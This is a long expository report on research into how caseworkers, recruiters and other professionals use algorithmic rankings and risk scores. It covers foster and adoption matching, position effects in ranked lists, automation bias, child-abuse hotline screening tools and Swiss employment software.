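In 2016, Moore and colleagues published a journal article on assessing the risk that a foster placement will be unstable. One way to test such an assessment is to compare placements inside and outside the level of care it recommends. This comes closer to testing whether following advice helps, but a worker may go outside the recommended level because every suitable home is full or because a child has just run away from one. Such placements might break down more often even if the recommendation had no value. The comparison also can't test whether a worker who chose the first home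 on a list did better than one who chose the fifth, because a level of care covers many homes.

Agencies can be interested in this kind of tool without strong evidence that it works. Casey Family Programs' *How can we improve placement stability for children in foster care?* (2018) describes a survey of child welfare leaders and professionals from 44 states and counties. The approaches they reported using to make placements more stable included matching children with homes so that the first placement is the best one.

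### Illinois compared a team with an algorithm

Illinois has much better data on how often people and software agree, but the data are about what type of placement a child needs, a decision made before anyone looks for a particular home. The options are an ordinary foster home, a specialized foster home, a group home or a residential treatment center. McClellan, Weiner and colleagues (2013) compared multidisciplinary teams' choices with an algorithm's in 7,816 decisions about 6,096 children over four years.

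The algorithm applies fixed rules to a standard assessment of the child, the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths. For residential treatment, a child must have both serious needs and dangerous behavior. Needs count as serious if two, such as depression or trouble controlling anger, are rated 3, or if three are rated 2. An intellectual or developmental disability rated 2 or 3 also counts. Behavior counts as dangerous if one behavior, such as setting fires or attempting to harm others, is rated 3, or if three are rated 2.

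For example, suppose a girl has ratings of 3 for depression and anger control and a rating of 2 for running away. She meets the first condition but not the second, so the algorithm does not recommend residential treatment. If she also has ratings of 2 for judgment and self-harm, it does.

The algorithm has no specific criteria for ordinary foster care. If the state's records show that a child is already in a foster home and no other rule applies, it recommends a foster home. When the team leaves such a child where he is, its decision automatically matches the recommendation. The agreement rate for foster homes therefore partly reflects this default, and gives little information about whether the team's reasoning matched the algorithm's rules.

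Across 3,911 placement records from Illinois, children consistently improved when the team and the algorithm agreed, whatever the type of placement. Results varied more when they disagreed. Children whom the team placed in a less restrictive setting than the algorithm recommended started with milder problems but improved less than children placed as it recommended. Those placed in a more restrictive setting than it recommended started with more severe problems, and fewer of the results on their improvement were statistically significant.

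These results have other possible explanations, so they don't establish that teams should follow the algorithm. Children with milder problems have less room to improve. Teams may also have chosen less restrictive settings because they saw strengths that the ratings missed, and those children might have done no better in a group home. Agreement may be more common in clear cases, where any sensible method would give the same answer and the child's needs are easier to meet. When teams didn't follow the recommendation, it may have been because that type of placement had no vacancy.

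Agreement also doesn't show that a team relied on the algorithm, because the team can reach the same decision without seeing its recommendation. Still, unlike the adoption evaluations, the study allows researchers to compare the algorithm's recommendation with the human decision for each child.

### What the activity logs leave out

The Florida platform produced nearly the same kind of record for families. In September 2020 it began logging what users did, originally to help fix problems with the interface. The logs run to the end of 2024 and cover 96 of the agency's children in 58 cases, because siblings share a case. They show the dates when the caseworker created the case, first opened the list of possible families, chose a match, placed the child and finalized the adoption.

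In more than half the cases, the caseworker opened the list within 20 days of creating the case. The median time from opening it to choosing a match was 52 days. Placing the child then took a median of 67 days, and finalizing the adoption took a median of 230 days from the first placement. Of the 58 cases, 27 ended in a final adoption, after an average of 432 days.

These times suggest that a better ranking could shorten only a fairly small part of the process. Even if caseworkers found the right family on the first day, the visits, the supervised months and the court proceedings would still take most of the time. But a good ranking could save a child much more time by avoiding a match that later fails and by making the search more likely to succeed.

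The logs can't show whether caseworkers followed the ranking during those 52 days. The agency did not track which families they viewed, and the status "matched" applies only to the family the caseworker finally chose. A caseworker who called the first family and spent seven weeks on interviews would leave the same log entries as one who called 11 families that refused and then matched the child with the twelfth.

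Caseworkers could also look at the families on a map instead of in a ranked list. A worker who wanted a boy to stay near his grandmother might start with the closest home and pay little attention to its rank. If that family adopted him, the adoption would count as a success for the platform, even if the software had ranked the family thirtieth.

None of the evaluations in Pennsylvania, Florida, Kansas or Illinois recorded the rank of each family that caseworkers contacted, or why caseworkers skipped higher-ranked families. Readers therefore can't tell whether a caseworker skipped three families because they had just taken in other children or because she disliked their photographs.

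## Experiments on people choosing from ranked lists

A ranked list has a position effect if a family is more likely to be chosen just because it is higher on the list. Researchers measure this effect by showing people the same candidates in different orders, assigned at random. They could not have measured it from the Florida logs, even if the logs had recorded each family's rank, because a good list puts suitable families near the top and caseworkers might have picked those families anyway.

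The best-known early experiments used search engines. Teams that included Thorsten Joachims (2005) and Bing Pan (2007) gave some people search results with the first two swapped or the whole page reversed. People still tended to click on whatever was at the top. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) reports that Joachims's team attributed this partly to trust in the search engine, and that the team found the relevance of the results also affected people's choices. A caseworker has more reason than someone using a search engine to look further down the list, because a bad first choice of family can waste days of her time rather than the few seconds lost to a bad click.

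A position effect can arise even if the caseworker does not trust the software. Suppose five identical families each have a 0.4 chance of proving suitable, and the caseworker investigates them in list order until one does. The child goes to the first family 40% of the time, the second 24%, the third 14%, the fourth 9% and the fifth 5%. If the agency shuffled the families, whichever one came first would have the 40% chance.

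### Why a falling choice rate proves little

An agency that found those percentages in its records could easily misread them, because the same pattern might appear if its caseworkers read every file, ignored the order and agreed with the software about which families were best.

Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, at Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off work shifts. The app shows each worker 16 jobs at a time, and workers can mark a job as a favorite to hear about new shifts. They marked about 37% of the jobs they saw, and they marked the job in sixteenth place about 10 percentage points less often than the job in first place. But Timee normally lists jobs in order of how likely the worker is to mark them, so the rate would fall down the list even if the order had no effect on workers. Sekiya and colleagues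 therefore treat the 10-point drop as purely descriptive, because position could account for most of it or almost none.

Their experiment instead randomized the method of selecting jobs. In January and February 2026, one of two neighboring prefectures, chosen at random, switched to a system that gave more exposure to jobs with unfilled shifts. Matches there rose by about nine a day compared with the other prefecture. With only two prefectures, a local change in either could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a list can affect matches through which options it includes as well as through their order.

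Workers were also 1.1 points less likely to mark a job for each earlier day they had seen it. Caseworkers might similarly lose interest in the few families who topped so many lists in Pennsylvania. But repetition may not have caused this drop either, because workers had already passed over the jobs that kept reappearing.

Jobs with open shifts attracted slightly fewer favorites, by 0.8 points, and Sekiya and colleagues suggest that workers may have taken the vacancies to mean the job was unpopular. A caseworker could draw the same conclusion about a family that has been available for years. Employers may not see availability as a bad sign. Donahue and colleagues cite a study of a labor market where job seekers could pay to signal availability, and most employers there seemed to choose the first available candidate.

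### Ranked job candidates

Sühr and colleagues randomized the order. They recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each person saw three lists of ten real workers from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, under invented names. The lists were for moving, event staffing and shopping jobs, and the person picked four workers from each, in order of preference.

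Each list had seven men and three women. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of three orders: TaskRabbit's own, which put the women between fourth and tenth place; a random order; or a "fair" order, with the women in second, fourth and sixth place. The figures below exclude a second version of the lists, in which the researchers swapped the genders.

| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
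|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The order of the list affected people's first choices much more than their four choices overall. For moving jobs, the fair order raised women's share of first choices by 17 percentage points compared with TaskRabbit's order, but raised their share of all four choices by only 5. The first-choice result is more relevant to a caseworker deciding which family to call first.

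A regression on the same data gives a rough estimate of the effect of rank. Among workers with similar reviews, reliability and experience, moving down about three places cut the odds of being someone's first choice roughly in half, but cut the odds of being among the four choices by only a fifth. For first choices, typical differences in rank mattered more than typical differences in reviews or completed tasks, but less than differences in reliability.

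People did look further down the list when a profile gave them a reason to. In one group of workers, the woman in sixth place had completed ten tasks, more than anyone else. The three women in that group received 47.5% of first choices for shopping jobs, although TaskRabbit had ranked them sixth, eighth and tenth. For moving jobs, they received 24.6% under TaskRabbit's order and 60.7% under the fair order. Only about 60 people saw each combination of workers, job and order, so these figures are imprecise.

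Participants in this experiment earned 85 cents for about six minutes' work and did not actually hire anyone. Some applied their own ideas of fairness, such as by picking people near the bottom to give beginners a chance. Participants also read in the instructions that an algorithm had analyzed full résumés, which they could not see. Following the order was therefore partly a sensible use of information, as it can be for a caseworker who knows that a proprietary score draws on questionnaires she hasn't read.

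The study may also understate how much ranking affects choices on longer lists. All ten workers were shown on one screen, so it was easy to consider everyone, but a caseworker with several hundred families on her list will never look at most of them.

### When people follow advice instead of checking

Advice can strongly influence people's choices even when it does not rank the candidates. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. All the candidates were men, and each participant compared White candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones.

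In most rounds, participants saw some candidates marked as recommended by a simulated AI. The recommendations were either neutral or biased toward one racial group, and the researchers varied the direction and strength of the bias. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. With biased advice, they chose the favored group up to 90% of the time. According to the trade publication HR Dive, participants' choices were as biased as the advice when the bias was moderate, and only slightly less biased than the advice when it was severe.

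The design made the AI's advice easy to follow. The researchers had first asked 40 other people to rate the work histories, and then used those with the most similar ratings, so participants lost little by letting the AI choose between nearly equal candidates. More participants might have rejected the AI's advice if one candidate had been clearly better. Caseworkers often face near ties too, especially when the software gives many families almost the same score.

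Experience with hiring or AI made no difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias in them. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. It also quotes one of the researchers, Aylin Caliskan, who did not want "to place all the responsibility on people using AI".

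Better advice can create a different problem by giving people less reason to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models someone who can either follow the software or put in the effort to find the right answer herself. If a correct decision is worth 1, she checks only when the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds the effort of checking, measured on the same scale.

Suppose a correct choice is worth 1 to a caseworker, a wrong choice is worth 0, and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. Checking always leads her to the correct choice, so it is worth 0.80. If the software is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75, so she checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she follows it without checking and gets 15% of cases wrong. She is better off with the more accurate software, even though she makes more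 mistakes. But those mistakes mostly harm the child, so what is best for her may not be best for the child.

Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters. He hired each for an hour to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that included math tests, so he knew which choices were right. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practiced with it before the main experiment. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

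Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the applications and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Most of this result came from experienced recruiters. They improved on the worse AI's advice, but with the better AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, and with a perfect AI, using their own judgment could only make them less accurate.

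In a popular account quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". A one-hour experiment can show that people put in less effort, but not that they lost a skill.

Checking less is often sensible. In the model of Donahue and colleagues, someone given a more accurate ranking should never search further down the list, and should sometimes stop sooner. Dell'Acqua's result gives agencies that improve their software reason not to assume that caseworkers will go on reading home studies as carefully as before. It applies to ranked lists only by analogy, since his recruiters saw one applicant at a time and could approve as many as they liked.

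### Admissions officers who hardly reacted

As described earlier, Lee and colleagues (including Joachims, from the early search experiments) found that showing admissions officers at a selective university the more favorable of two models' scores had no clear effect on admission, although the results above might suggest that a different score would change many decisions.

The scores ran from 1 to 10, and when the two models disagreed, they differed by about two points on average. If officers had been following the scores, larger gaps should have had larger effects, but the results showed no such pattern. In one group with a three-point gap, the more favorable score was associated with an admission rate 3.7 percentage points lower, while in another group with a four-point gap, it was associated with a rate 3.7 percentage points higher. There was also no clear effect among applicants who received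 a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best chances of admission.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but ignored small differences. In an adoption agency, caseworkers who ignored the list would avoid its errors but gain nothing from its good advice. Those who ignored only small differences would benefit from the good advice, but a large error could still mislead them.

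The experiment also measured admissions, but the university introduced the score partly to help officers decide which applications to read early and identify those that might otherwise get too little attention. Officers could have followed the score closely when deciding what to read first without changing who got in, because a person eventually reviewed every application.

A caseworker who stops at the first suitable family does not review the families listed after it. In the example with five identical families, the order of the list determined where the children were placed, even though the caseworker judged each family fairly. By contrast, an admissions officer who read all five equally good applications in the same order could still admit the fifth applicant.

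### Which results apply to the first call

No experiment has varied all the conditions that differ between these studies, so any explanation of their different results is partly guesswork. Expertise is one possible explanation, since the admissions officers were experienced professionals and the Mechanical Turk workers were not, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the bail judges who changed their decisions after receiving recommendations were professionals too.

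Lee and colleagues also cite two court studies with contrasting results. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, though they remained lenient toward young defendants and used the scores less over time. A randomized trial of a different risk score found little overall effect on judges' decisions. So far, there is little reason to assume that training will keep a caseworker from being misled by a bad list. The next section covers experiments with civil servants, whose jobs are closer to a caseworker's.

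Time may matter more. The TaskRabbit participants spent at most about two minutes on each list, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters had less than a minute and a half per applicant. Laboratory studies that Lee and colleagues cite found that people under time pressure stay close to the score they see. The Florida caseworkers took a median of 52 days to choose a match, which left plenty of time to correct a first impression. But that figure covers the whole search, and a caseworker with dozens of other children may take only a few minutes to decide whom to call first.

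The caseworker also sees families in ranked order, while the admissions officers saw a score for each applicant. About 2,000 applicants shared each score from 1 to 10, so an officer could not use the score to choose among them. A ranked list puts someone first, and it can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in rank. In the Pennsylvania example, cautious answers lowered a family's score by about five percentage points. If 60 other families had scores within that gap, the family would drop 60 places.

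The size of the error probably matters too. The admissions models usually disagreed only slightly, whereas the most biased advice in the Washington experiment recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. Matching software can make both small and large errors. An outdated answer might move a family down one place, but a false "fire starter" label on the child's form could push a family so far down the list that the caseworker doesn't see them.

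The officers and caseworkers also differ in accountability. Lee and colleagues think the university's professional norms may have helped officers use their own judgment. A caseworker has to justify a proposed match to a committee, but the committee has little reason to ask about the order of her calls.

Choosing which family to call first is more like the choices in the hiring experiments than like university admissions. The caseworker chooses quickly from a ranked list, large errors can go unnoticed, and few people will question her choice. Her later decision about whether the family suits the child is more like an admissions decision, because by then she has read the home study and spoken to the family. The order of the list will therefore probably influence the calls more than the judgments that follow. Agencies could measure its effect on calls by randomly reordering families with nearly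 equal scores, a design discussed later.

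## How child-protection workers used algorithmic risk scores

Most of what researchers know about social workers and algorithms comes from child-abuse hotlines. When a teacher, doctor or neighbor reports a family, a worker or a small team either screens the report in, which means sending someone to find out whether the child is safe, or screens it out. (Agencies call this visit an investigation, but "inquiry" avoids confusion with the investigation of a possible match.)

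Hotline software scores each report separately rather than ranking families. The worker has to decide whether to investigate one family, often within minutes. She has already heard the allegation, so she knows about the family even if its score is low, whereas a worker using a ranked list may never see a family near the bottom. In that respect, hotline work is more like judging one family late in a matching search than choosing whom to call first.

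### Workers who saw the wrong score

The best-known tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. It predicts a family's long-term involvement with the child welfare system, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The first version drew on records of the family's past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health services. One statistical model estimated the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the software labeled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it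 out. The county replaced this version in December 2018.

After the launch, the county discovered that the software was calculating some scores from wrong data. Database queries that should have returned facts such as a family's earlier contact with the agency sometimes returned zero. Most scores were correct or nearly so, but some placement scores were more than 12 points too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the scores with the right data and compares them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. It leaves out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

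| What the worker saw | Share of reports screened in |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | about 30% |

Workers overrode the mandatory label in about a third of cases, and somewhat more often when the label was a mistake. They were much better at correcting scores that were too low. Among families who should have had the label, workers screened in about the same share whatever the screen showed. They showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

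The outcomes of the visits that followed support the workers' judgment. Among screened-in families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

It is less clear that workers were catching errors, because the fault changed only the score, and a worker who ignored the score and read the file would have produced much the same figures. Workers did not ignore the tool completely, though. After the launch, they still screened in about 45% of all reports, but the rate for families who met the criteria for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. The label doesn't seem to explain the whole rise, because workers screened in those families about as often when the fault had removed the label. Perhaps workers learned from the tool which histories to take seriously, or something else changed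 in August 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the type of calls, but they studied only one county and had no control group.

The "correct" scores are also imperfect, because the researchers calculated them later, when some records had changed. For example, the agency might now suspect a different adult. If inquiries added damaging facts to the records, the later scores would be higher for the families workers had screened in, making the workers' decisions look better than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

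Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, so some may have screened in a wrongly labeled family to avoid the trouble of asking. The 57% therefore probably overstates how many of these families they thought needed a visit. But the approval requirement can't explain why workers also accepted other high scores below the mandatory range, where they were free to disagree. A more likely reason is that they feared missing an abused child. A caseworker doesn't have that fear when software ranks a good adoptive family too low.

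Allegheny's workers could see the true history on another screen, and this detail matters most for matching tools. A caseworker who opens a home study can likewise notice that the software has recorded experienced parents as having no experience. But the same mistake may push the family down the list, so that she never opens the study.

Allegheny's workers had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without a tool. An agency with high turnover can't assume that its future staff will check a tool as well as its first users did, although the finding doesn't prove that the newer workers trusted the scores too much.

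### Racial gaps with and without the workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions in Allegheny County with those the tool would have made alone. The tool alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. When workers made the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they assessed the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

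*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes workers as overriding the tool's "erroneous decisions", but nobody can tell which decisions were errors from the size of the gap between Black and white families. Workers could narrow that gap by making fewer unnecessary visits to Black families, by making more unnecessary visits to white families, or by missing abuse of Black children. The county also never meant the tool to make decisions by itself.

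Rittenhouse and coauthors make a more practical comparison, between workers with the tool and workers without it. In an article accepted in May 2026, they find that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both screening and removal from home. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because the workers and the tool could each have offset some of the other's bias. Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped develop the tool, coauthored an earlier version of the article.

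The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019) objected that the county was claiming success for drawing more white children into the system instead of fewer children of color. Data from De-Arteaga and colleagues partly support this objection. After the launch, the screen-in rate rose slightly for white children, but it also fell slightly for Black children. The value of the extra visits to white families depends on what they found or prevented. Rittenhouse's analysis of mistaken screen-ins and screen-outs suggests that the tool improved welfare for both groups.

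### What workers said about the scores

Only one of the works that Saxena and colleagues reviewed in 2020 had consulted child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed call workers in Allegheny County. How much the workers relied on the risk score depended partly on what they knew about a family from information the tool lacked, and partly on what they believed the tool was good at. They also felt pressure from their organization to use it. They were aware that the tool predicted a family's chance of contact with the system over the next two years, which is little help in deciding, as they had to, whether a child is safe now.

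When people explain past decisions, they may make them sound more reasoned than they were. These workers also had a motive to stress their independence, because critics had said such tools replaced human judgment.

Recordings of real decisions avoid some of these problems. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20, and told those teams to do so only after their first discussion.

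The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both changes led to more scrutiny of the family. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the other, a team was going to screen out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team asked the colleagues handling that case to look into the new allegation.

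Workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score whom the county was expected to remove from home, but the teams discussed only the score. The score alone can be misleading. In another Colorado county with a similar tool, a child who scored 15 out of 20 had a 14% chance of removal, while a child who scored 20 had a 48% chance.

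When a high or low score differed from the team's judgment, workers usually explained it away, often for sound reasons. The tool did not use the new report, so the score could not reflect an injury the child had suffered that week, and a high score could reflect old problems that the agency had already dealt with. But workers also wrongly assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score. This tool did not use those records, so a worker who dismissed a high score as the result of a father's arrests would be discounting the family's other history for no reason.

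Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their sample was small. Their estimate is compatible with a ten-point higher score lowering the odds of a screen-in by about 60%, raising them by almost 80%, or anything in between. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them. The tool was new, and some workers admitted they hadn't read the training materials. The transcripts are better evidence of how workers reasoned than of how much the scores influenced their decisions.

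### Advice that fits what people already believe

The researchers did not see any worker in Douglas County question a score that matched the worker's own view. One worker said that "if your decision is supported", then "you're good". This resembles selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe. A worker who does this may feel that she is checking the software, even though she questions only the scores that differ from her own view.

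*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias, which is undue reliance on algorithmic advice, and selective adherence, which is following advice more often when it matches a stereotype. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern.

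The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this made them more alert to bias. Their caution may not be typical, and it could fade as the scandal recedes. The study measured automation bias by comparing how civil servants responded to algorithms and to human experts, so someone who accepted every prediction from both without thinking would show no automation bias.

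An agency that matches children with families could easily miss selective adherence. Suppose a caseworker doubts that single men make good adoptive parents. She skips a single man at the top of one list and accepts without question another single man's low ranking on a second list. Her records show one override and one decision that followed the software, which looks like a healthy balance.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

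None of these studies shows whether giving workers a score made children safer. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in one of Colorado's largest counties. The results here are from the paper's February 2026 version.

For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to go through new reports. The trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have a risk score available to the team or not. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment. The score predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, nearly all of which workers could already look up, and it did not use the new allegation. When a score was available, a worker could look it up after the team had heard the allegation and before the team discussed what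 to do. This was voluntary, but teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Access to the score did not change the overall rate of inquiries, which was about 30%, or make teams more likely to screen in children with high scores. Teams with access nevertheless seem to have chosen better among the reports. Among screened-out children, those in the tool group later had fewer signs of harm in their hospital records, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Because children were assigned to the groups at random and teams screened out similar shares of each, this suggests that teams with the tool left fewer endangered children without a visit. Among screened-in children, visiting workers found injuries on about 11% in the tool group and 6% in the control group.

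Hospital admissions involving an injury were 21% lower in the tool group, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2% (p = 0.068). A broader index combining injuries with five other possible signs of maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial but had not decided how to combine them. The trial did not detect any change in how often people reported the children again or how often the county removed them from home.

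The gains also depend heavily on a small number of children. The share with extremely high values on the harm index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or about 20 fewer children. Preventing serious harm to 20 children would be a large benefit for a tool that cost about $280,000 over two years. But with so few children, a second trial could easily find a much smaller effect, or a larger one.

The score improved decisions even though it didn't make workers favor high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills think this happened because it gave teams a quick summary of the family's history, so they could spend more effort on what had changed and what the new allegation meant. Teams with a score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Almost all the benefit came from complicated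 reports, including those whose notes expressed uncertainty. A high score also doesn't mean a visit will help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already been the subject of an inquiry in the previous year.

This explanation is plausible, but small changes in wording are weak evidence for it. Seeing any number may instead have reminded teams to think about the family's history. For 11% of the children in the tool group, workers tried to look up a score and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the control group, which is some evidence that a reminder alone wasn't enough, but Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any displayed number would have had the same effect.

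The score seems to have helped more in this trial than in Douglas County, perhaps because teams in the trial saw it before they discussed what to do. Douglas County's teams had already reached a view when they saw the score, and they mostly defended that view. A caseworker who opens a ranked list at the start of a search is more like the teams in the trial.

Grimon and Mills have corrected some of the trial results they reported in earlier drafts. One draft reported that teams with the tool became less likely to screen in high-scoring children. That result came from including 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not use the tool. Earlier drafts also reported a highly statistically significant reduction in health gaps between disadvantaged children and others, but that significance was due to an error in using statistical software. The estimated reductions are still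 large, though chance could explain them.

The results on race also need caution. Without the tool, teams screened in Black children with below-average risk scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had screened in the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the software, children did slightly better when workers made the decisions with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The software alone would have screened in significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the tool did. As in Allegheny County, the workers' discretion seems to have prevented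 larger gaps between groups, but the evidence that it also kept children safer is weaker.

### Where the tools stand now

Agencies in several states use algorithmic risk scores. Allegheny County (2024) lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the users. But about two thirds of states have a version of an older system in which workers fill in a standard risk assessment by hand. Oregon dropped its algorithm in 2022, and Grimon and Mills report that concerns about bias have held back adoption in some states.

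*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a second randomized trial, found a more direct effect. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

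These results differ from those in Colorado, where the tool did not lead to more inquiries about high-scoring children and had no clear effect on later reports. Supervisors in Northampton County were choosing which cases to examine more closely, which may be a different kind of decision from the one in Colorado. Fewer later reports also do not necessarily mean that children were safer. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents a neighbor might have reported, so reports could fall even if the child would have been safe at home.

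*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states. Where agencies adopted predictive tools for use during inquiries, workers confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that workers wrongly accused fewer families or that they missed more maltreatment.

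In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) report that a tool in a large western county reduced inquiries into low-risk reports but not into higher-risk ones. The county's system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created a possible natural experiment. Haim and Vaithianathan say they compared the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions, but later say that unreliable timestamps made this method impossible. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence about the tool's effect. Vaithianathan's research center also develops such tools.

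The paper also reports that supervisors looked at the score more often over time, while it seemed to affect decisions less. They may have learned to anticipate the score, or they may have kept opening it after they stopped taking it seriously. In either case, an agency that counts only how often its staff open a score or a ranked list would see rising use.

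## How employment, refugee and housing caseworkers used recommendations

Two randomized trials in Switzerland tested how officials used software when they didn't have to follow its advice. The software didn't change which programs employment caseworkers chose for the unemployed. Officers who assign refugees to regions followed about 97% of recommendations, even when a random draw had produced them. Neither job is the same as finding a family for a child, but both trials recorded each recommendation and the decision that followed, and both had a comparison group, which the evaluations of adoption tools lacked.

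### Job centers that ignored the predictions

A Swiss employment caseworker meets each unemployed client about once a month and can send the client to a program, such as a language course or subsidized work. A client who refuses to go temporarily loses benefits. Earlier studies had found that caseworkers chose programs no better than random assignment would have, so the government tried giving caseworkers predictions. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the trial in 21 employment offices between May and December 2005.

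The software used the records of 460,442 past jobseekers. For each type of program, it predicted how many of the next 12 months a client would spend in stable employment, meaning a job that lasts at least three months. The paper gives an example for one client:

| Option | Predicted months in stable employment |
|---|---|
| No program for now | 6.7 |
| Computer skills | 6.1 |
| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
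| Language skills | 4.1 |
| Employment program | 3.0 |
| Job search and personality courses | 2.7 |

The software also showed the statistical uncertainty in its ranking by marking in green the options that might be the best. In this example, the green options were "computer skills" and "no program". It recommended that caseworkers choose a green option, with a slight preference for the one at the top.

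The researchers randomly selected half of the regular caseworkers in each office to have access to the predictions. They randomized caseworkers rather than clients because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might apply what she learned to the rest. Those with access got a one-hour introduction and could look up any client at any time. They kept full discretion and could ignore a prediction without penalty.

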